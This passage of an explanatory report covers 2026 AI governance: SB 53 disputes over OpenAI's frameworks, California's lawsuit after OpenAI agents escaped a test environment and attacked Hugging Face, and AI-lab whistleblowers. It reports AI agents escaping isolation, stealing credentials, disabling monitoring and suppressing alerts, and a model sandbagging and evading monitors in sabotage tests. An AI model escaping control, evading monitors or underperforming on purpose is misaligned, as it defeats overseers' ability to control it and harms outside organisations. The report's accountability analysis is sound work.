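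In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune went back to the February dispute and reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the safeguards at issue in place. The Midas Project had picked out a requirement that turned out to matter, though that falls short of predicting the break-in. The agents ran on different, experimental models, and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards would have stopped them.

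OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had also introduced new monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs.

### The missing risk tiers

By then SB 53 no longer bound OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework, because in May the company had named its Frontier Governance Framework as the binding document instead. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond the law. A dispute like the one in February would therefore be harder to bring under SB 53.

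The Midas Project's second accusation, in September, relied on the new document. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It describes risk tiers numbered one to three. Forlini reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving a tier for any of them. The maximum penalty for these three alleged violations would be $3 million, or $1 million each.

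Whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers depends on several passages in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which point in different directions.

| Subject of the passage | What OpenAI wrote | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing risks | It uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI |
| Deciding whether to accept a risk | It reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | The Midas Project |
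| Loss of control | Its tiers are "exploratory", except for risks from AI that improves itself | OpenAI |
| Harmful manipulation | It gives no numbered tiers | OpenAI |
| Reporting | It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting | Both |

The accusation, at least as Fortune reported it, is too broad. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had promised to assign each model a tier from one to three in all four categories, and that each tier came with its own safeguards. But the framework has no numbered tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards, without listing them for each tier. OpenAI also doesn't explicitly say that it will publish a tier.

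The missing tier hardly matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the Preparedness Framework's highest level, because with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 in the other framework describes almost exactly the same ability, so any reader, including the attorney general, can work out the tier by comparing the two documents.

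The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so there is no equivalent rating. But the card does contain relevant evidence. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade oversight, Astra could deliberately underperform without getting caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage it had been told to attempt.

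Those findings bear on the boundary between the first two tiers. A model reaches Tier 2 if it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection" by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI could argue either way about whether Astra's results count as reliable evasion, but the tiers are meant to make the company take a position.

The Midas Project's best argument comes from SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results. The Act covers loss of control but not manipulation. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control and kept it private, it arguably left out a result that it had to publish. If it never assigned one, it is hard to see how it reviewed the tiers before accepting the risk, as it says in its framework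 that it does. OpenAI could reply that an exploratory tier was not yet practicable and that the alignment section of the card was a sufficient summary.

OpenAI made neither of those points to Fortune. It said it was confident in its compliance and restated how its two frameworks relate, which doesn't answer the question of where the tiers were. The Astra card's change log lists six revisions up to 29 September, two weeks after the accusation, and none adds a tier.

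The September accusation has a stronger legal basis than February's but less to do with actual safety. The missing loss-of-control tier looks like a real gap in reporting, though a company could fill it with one sentence and be no safer. Neither accusation has led to an announced penalty under SB 53.

Nolan worked on both Fortune stories, and Fortune also reported Google's missing system card in 2025. To reach the public, watchdogs may depend on a handful of reporters who already know enough about safety frameworks to check claims about them.

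### The incident that officials acted on

Officials moved much faster over the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Not For Private Gain wrote in a September summary that about 700 agents had taken part, stolen internal credentials and copied private code.

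Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after the victim, Hugging Face, had disclosed it and gone to the police. Fire-alarm oversight works best when, as here, somebody has suffered an obvious harm and knows whom to tell. It works less well for a missing paragraph in a system card, which harms nobody in particular.

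Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve everything it had relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Brenna Bird of Iowa, a Republican, led the group. Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, also a Republican, joined it, and his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presented the letter as a demand for accountability. Telling a company to preserve records is a modest step, but officials usually take it when they think they may need the records later.

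After the break-in, OpenAI requested an amendment to SB 53 that would make companies monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request implies that OpenAI didn't think the law already required this.

TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said at a conference in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. He called it "a top priority". The Los Angeles Times reports that he announced a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the subpoena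 to October.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI's commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

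*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, cites two laws on its first page, neither of them SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI broke it by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested its models, and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is the law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

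Both are old, general laws that apply to any business, and Bonta led with them rather than with SB 53, which was written for frontier AI. The two citations on the first page don't rule out a role for SB 53 later in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and the state can use it to argue that a company broke some other statute.

Part of his reason was probably that the agents were running in tests, and OpenAI's framework under SB 53 applies mainly to models the company has released. The framework does say, in a list of protections against insiders, that OpenAI by default runs models in isolated environments with restricted outside access. A lawyer could try to build a case on that sentence, though OpenAI would answer that this was a default, not a guarantee that nothing would ever get out.

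The remedies are also broader. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants court orders, the return of money that OpenAI gained unfairly, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, it would take 200 violations by both defendants to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could find thousands of violations if it counted, say, every customer who received a misleading statement. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the fine.

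Most of the evidence in the complaint's opening paragraphs comes from OpenAI. The state quotes or paraphrases the company's public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and calls those assurances misleading. It says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also uses OpenAI's disclosure to the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK rightly cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

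The state took other evidence from OpenAI's own research. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites a November paper in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

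The subpoenas seem to have produced much less. The California Attorney General's Office describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state is a party to the dispute, but if its account is accurate, even an official with the power to demand documents has had to argue largely from what the company chose to publish, as watchdogs do.

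Outsiders do appear in those opening paragraphs. The state quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It says OpenAI and unnamed third parties have identified similar attacks. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that about 700 agents joined the attack. METR's investigators, working with OpenAI's permission, had published the same number in August.

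Neither the official announcement's summary nor the complaint's introduction credits a watchdog. Several watchdogs had been trying to get Bonta's attention. EyesOnOpenAI wrote to him in May to ask him to reopen the restructuring deal, as the Economic Security Project announced, and The Midas Project made its second accusation in the same month that he confirmed he was examining OpenAI. The state's claim that OpenAI broke its own policies sounds like something The Midas Project would write. None of this shows that the watchdogs influenced the suit. The break-in, which OpenAI had called a "warning shot", gave Bonta ample reason to act without them.

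OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. His point about other labs has some support, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also escaped their test environments and entered three outside organisations' systems, according to Engadget. Bonta has said he is examining Anthropic too, but has sued only OpenAI.

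OpenAI and the state mean different things by transparency. OpenAI has published a lot, including findings that embarrass it, and the state has put those findings in its complaint. The state objects that OpenAI decides what to publish and won't answer detailed questions about the rest. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke either law.

Bonta's office has now asked anyone with information relevant to the case to come forward through its website, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's current and former staff are the most likely to have useful information.

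### What Congress has promised

Federal lawmakers have so far promised more than they have done. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that they and outside groups want to examine. The investigations of the technology industry that were furthest along that autumn were about Nvidia and the sale of its chips to China. The chairs who could demand records from AI companies don't take over until January, and some were already lobbying against a proposed special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

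The Tech Oversight Project, which had helped make the OpenAI Files, urged Democrats to call technology executives to public hearings. Congressional staff have little time to write questions for members to ask, so an indexed archive of a company's past promises would be useful to them. Hearings also put executives' answers on the record, where a watchdog can compare them with the company's next system card.

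Some lawmakers want to depend less on outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, that would be a move from alarms towards patrols. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

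More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to work out the causes quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. It intends to get information from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

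## What happened after employees spoke out?

Employees of AI companies know things that trackers can't find in a system card and that an attorney general may struggle to get even with a subpoena. But the best-known insiders rarely revealed much of what they knew. Most resigned and gave the public a general warning.

### Three ways of speaking out

News stories tend to call all of these people whistleblowers, but Merriam-Webster's definition, as quoted by Untold Mag, covers only an employee who reports wrongdoing to a government or law enforcement agency.

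An employee can tell a manager or an authority that the organisation has broken a particular rule, as some OpenAI insiders did in 2024 when they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee can also disclose documents so that outsiders can judge the company's conduct for themselves. In August 2025, for example, Reuters published the contents of an internal Meta policy on how chatbots could talk to children. Or an employee can resign and warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

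A regulator can investigate a reported violation, and a journalist can ask a company whether a document is real. They can do less with a warning, because readers mostly have to decide how far they trust the person giving it. But giving a warning is safer for that person because it doesn't require revealing anything confidential. That may be why people who use their own names so often choose to give warnings.

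### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. In April 2024 he announced on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had resigned. In a comment on 11 May, he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left and had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth between $1.7 million and $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

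He revealed almost nothing about OpenAI's technology and was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. But the agreement itself was news. It forbade signers from admitting that it existed, so outsiders had little chance of hearing about it until someone refused to sign.

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he said of the clause, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

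Vox then obtained hundreds of leaked documents. They showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, Gizmodo reported. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but the signatures made his explanation much harder to believe.

On 23 May, a day after that leak, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing agreements, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

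Outsiders still can't tell how complete the release was. AIWI cites a LessWrong post suggesting that more than 500 people may have signed, and says only five have publicly confirmed their release. The low number doesn't mean the rest are still bound, because most people have no reason to announce their release, but anyone who is still bound may not be free to say so.

The case also affected Anthropic, which had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, after people began discussing these terms publicly, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said it would not enforce the old agreements and that people who had signed one were free to say so.

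### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

Lawrence Lessig, who later filed the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented him and his allies without charge. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

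Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not cover them well, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not ban or punish criticism related to risk, including by withholding equity.
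- Staff would have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would allow current and former staff to raise concerns openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last request was the boldest. The signatories softened it by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first.

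OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request in May. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also mentioned an anonymous staff hotline, running since April. But the letter had requested a channel to regulators and independent experts, not a company hotline, and Held's statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four principles. Google didn't respond to requests for comment.

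The complaint to the SEC was much more specific. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that a representative of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to the commission's chair on 1 July about a formal complaint they had recently filed. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff sign agreements waiving some of their federal rights. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that the letter asked the commission to investigate OpenAI's past agreements and check its efforts to fix them. OpenAI's promises in May therefore did not settle the complaint, which was partly about whether the old contracts had broken the law.

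Of all the cases here, this is the closest to the dictionary definition of whistleblowing. The complainants named a rule, went to the SEC, which enforces it, and could point to written contracts. Yet more than two years later, there is no public sign that the SEC has acted.

The complaint had more effect in Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had received the SEC letter from the whistleblowers. On 1 August, he gave OpenAI two weeks to provide its revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigations (Grassley, 2024). In September, William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, testified to the Senate.

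Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His 2024 letter to Altman cites both the SEC complaint and the Right to Warn letter, so the insiders very probably influenced his bill. AIWI also credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, but the evidence for that is weaker. AIWI notes in its own case study that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, already had whistleblower provisions, and it concedes in its newsletter that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and the new policies is unknown.

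### A disputed dismissal and two resignations

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch, reportedly of an "adult mode", and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue for a stronger federal law. Koch co-founded AIWI, so the paper is not neutral. But it makes the fair point that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but an employer can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained. Other employees can't tell whether the dismissal was retaliation, so they may hesitate to raise concerns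 even if it wasn't.

Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other that February. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter on 9 February saying that "the world is in peril." He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

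In a New York Times essay, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". She argued that an advertising business built on this archive could push OpenAI to manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News requested comment for *AI safety shake-up*, though it had said earlier that it was exploring sustainable ways to make money.

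Hitzig criticised a business decision that OpenAI could reverse, while Sharma did not make clear in his letter what he wanted Anthropic to do. As far as is publicly known, neither resignation changed company policy.

### Jacob Coxon and the warning that reached Congress

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years making models more capable through work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had been at OpenAI until July, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). If that is right, he had worked at Anthropic for only about two months.

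He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood but felt they had to win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He disclosed no documents and did not accuse either company of breaking a particular rule. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

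Coxon resigned shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Employees who leave can forfeit shares that have not yet vested, but he had probably not been there long enough to earn many. He also decided to leave the AI industry altogether, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026).

Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said researchers' methods could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

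Hubinger also stressed that he considered the risk from present models low and that Anthropic was trying its best. His estimate of the danger was not especially unusual. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of advanced AI. I find Hubinger's admission about the missing plan more informative than anything in Coxon's posts, because he leads the work in question.

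Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Bernie Sanders cited a poll in favour of banning superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the posts "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch Bill.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. But the article appeared only four days after the posts, and Cruz and Sanders had each already been working on AI legislation. Representative Lori Trahan said at the time that it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines", but in November she was still reworking her own bill.

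An effect on the companies is even harder to trace. Both had paused some tests during the summer, after their agents broke into outside systems. Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The National.

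Within weeks, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing frontier development, and Altman and Musk agreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". After talks at the White House, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, promised to "self-police" AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026). The break-ins and the July petition by employees of frontier companies added to the pressure for this promise, and Coxon's posts may have too.

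### Joe Benton and David Robinson

Coxon's resignation persuaded at least one other person to speak out. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he had intended to explain his decision at some point, and that Coxon's posts made him want to do it now.

Benton shared Coxon's fears and asked companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to building AI that improves itself. He also asked for stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks on whether companies meet those standards. He pointed out that companies could face antitrust claims if they agreed to slow down together.

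David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic in early October. His resignation matters particularly to watchdogs because trackers had been comparing documents he helped produce. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture and pace. The company relies on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees some failures, which will become more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, and to develop better science for making models behave safely before building significantly more capable ones.

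OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It said it was ensuring that its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. In November it named four groups of embedded evaluators, which was part of what Robinson wanted, but Altman had promised such access before Robinson's essay appeared.

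Robinson admitted that resigning from an AI company with a warning had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Each new resignation probably attracts less attention unless the person has an unusual position, as he did, or reveals something new.

### Why the exit agreements changed and the race did not

Kokotajlo's comment on a specialist forum led OpenAI to change its contracts in 12 days. Coxon reached a far larger audience, but no company policy is known to have changed because of him. The obvious explanation is that Kokotajlo's 2024 case had documents. Without them, readers would have had to choose between believing Altman and believing former employees who were mostly forbidden to speak.

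OpenAI could also fix the problem easily. It could release its former staff with a memo, and by its own account it was giving up a threat it had never carried out. Bloomberg reported that some of its current staff were unhappy about the terms too. Coxon, by contrast, was objecting to the competition between the companies, which neither company could end alone. Even with leaked documents, he would probably not have won a quick concession.

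The SEC complaint was also backed by contracts, but no known enforcement followed. Evidence helped most when journalists had published it and the company could easily fix the problem. A general warning may work slowly, by changing what politicians are willing to say or by encouraging colleagues to speak out. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all spoke out within days of Coxon's posts, but it is too early to know what their statements will lead to.

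### What AIWI's case studies found

AIWI identified more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and has published studies of 22. Six of the 22 involve named people, and three of those six are unrelated to the safety rules of today's frontier developers: Lukasz Krupski reported dangers at Tesla, Jack Poulson opposed a censored search engine that Google was building for China, and Frances Haugen disclosed Facebook's internal research. The other three involve Timnit Gebru at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft, and Kokotajlo, who is counted together with the Right to Warn signatories.

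Most of the named insiders raised their concerns internally first and went outside when that failed. AIWI also found that all six cases had some "company impact", and that two influenced legislation. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because AIWI could only find cases that had become publicly known and probably missed many that had achieved nothing. It also counts greater public scrutiny as impact, a standard that Coxon met on his first day.

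The European Commission proposed the EU's Digital Services Act in December 2020, before Haugen came forward. She may have influenced the final text, but AIWI's claim that her testimony directly shaped the law needs care.

The personal consequences varied a lot. Three of the six employees founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski, whose reports contributed to a recall of two million Teslas, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still unemployed when AIWI published its findings.

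The other 16 cases come from AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which covers March 2025 to February 2026. They include some of the clearest disclosures of internal information at frontier companies. This is how AIWI describes four of them:

| Company and date | Insiders | What they disclosed | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Eight people familiar with its testing | OpenAI had cut safety testing of its leading models from months to days | METR supported the account, and members of Congress asked questions |
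| Meta, August 2025 | One employee | A 200-page policy allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | Meta confirmed and revised the policy, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies |
| xAI, September 2025 | More than 30 current and former workers | Users had asked Grok for child sexual abuse material, and it had sometimes produced it | Authorities in several countries opened investigations |
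| OpenAI, February 2026 | One person | OpenAI had used a customised ChatGPT to find out which staff had access to leaked information | Legal scholars raised questions under California labour law |

The Meta case is the strongest of these because the company confirmed the document was real and then changed it. In the last case, the customised ChatGPT could help identify leakers by searching employees' emails and Slack messages and comparing them with news articles. Mint also reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, though that doesn't establish that they were whistleblowers.

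AIWI argues that anonymous disclosures are now far more common than named ones, since it found 16 anonymous cases in a year and only six named ones across nearly a decade. The comparison is shaky, partly because some of the 16 are hardly whistleblowing. One is about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, which became known largely because the nonprofits that received them spoke publicly. Another describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and its sources include senior government officials. AIWI's summary also attributes six of the cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, while its detailed list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

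The evidence for the claimed effects is uneven too. AIWI lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of a Washington Post story published only days earlier, but the police had probably been planning the raid before then. AIWI says it relied on public sources and did not contact the companies. It wants the collection to help insiders decide whether to speak. The collection is a good guide to what has happened to other people, but insiders can't use it to judge how likely speaking out is to work.

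### Should safety staff leave or stay?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers at those companies. Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes clashed with the main aim of getting the next model out more easily. He said he had once played down the risks himself so he could keep doing research he loved. He asked those who stay to think honestly about whether they wanted to be part of the effort, but did not condemn them.

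Bengio conceded that there were "real reasons" to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. He also had his own reason to want people to leave. He told readers that his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design, needed people like them. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

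The usual argument for staying is that somebody less careful would take the job. Benton described former colleagues who felt trapped between that outcome and taking part in enormous harm themselves. The argument applies to Robinson's job, because OpenAI will presumably keep publishing system cards, and his successor will help decide how much outsiders learn from them. But Robinson had written the reports for 12 launches and still concluded that the company was not careful enough. He said he should have stayed and fought to change the culture, but that the speed of work made this nearly impossible.

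Leaving doesn't necessarily slow the race between AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a company they presented as more responsible, and it became OpenAI's chief rival. Two of the Right to Warn signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, later joined Anthropic. Others moved to nonprofits, and Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind, where he leads a team that studies how models work internally.

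Nanda, Hubinger and Marks also show that some employees can criticise the industry publicly and keep their jobs. The case for staying seems strong to me for employees like them who can publish research and speak frankly, but much weaker for those whose managers ignore their objections and whose contracts prevent them from telling anyone else.

Some people can avoid the choice by joining an outside evaluator, as Benton did. METR's investigators saw inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in without working there. But such jobs are scarce, and the companies still decide how much access evaluators get.

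## What protects employees who report a danger?

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. An AI company can put the public in serious danger without breaking any law, and an employee who reports that danger may have no protection if the company then fires her.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal government staff can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public whether or not anyone has acted illegally. Sayidali and colleagues explain that for private companies, federal law covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing, which exclude most AI safety warnings. Most states protect only reports of legal violations. Suppose that before July 2026 an OpenAI employee had warned a government body that the company's agents could escape a test and attack a firm such as Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law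 would have protected that employee.

In an invented example, Mara tests AI agents for a large frontier developer in San Francisco. A new agent keeps escaping its isolated test environment and trying to enter other computers. Her managers add a safeguard she considers flimsy, and they plan to release the agent in two weeks. She thinks it could get into a hospital's network and that patients could die, but she can't say how many. The company's safety framework lets management decide which safeguards are sufficient, and she knows of no law that management is breaking.

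### California's threshold

Until 2026, Mara would have had little protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who tell a manager or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 added protection for reporting dangers that are legal, but only for certain jobs and certain dangers.

Mara would first have to be a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". She almost certainly qualifies, because she tests agents for dangerous behaviour. It is less clear which other staff do. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, suggests that most employees whose work relates to safety probably count. Information security staff might too, because one type of critical incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes harm.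 But a court could limit the group to the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors don't count, although companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models.

The danger must also be one of the kinds that the Act lists. The danger from Mara's agent qualifies because the agent could attack other computers by itself or escape the company's control. If she instead feared that a criminal would order the agent to attack hospitals, that danger would not be on the list, even if many hospitals were at risk.

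The hardest condition for her to meet is the size of the danger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A network failure that might kill 20 patients is too small. Ten such failures at different hospitals in different months might not qualify either, because a judge could treat them as ten incidents.

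The Act can protect Mara before any harm occurs, because a risk is by definition something that hasn't happened yet. She would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and would not have to be right. Some critics make the Act sound even narrower than it is. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The outlet's comparison table wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

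Rosenberg has a better point about how the threshold will affect people. Nobody can say very confidently whether an untested danger would hurt 40 people or 60, and an employee deciding whether to risk her job will notice that. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage reports and says it has no precedent in other states' laws on reporting dangers.

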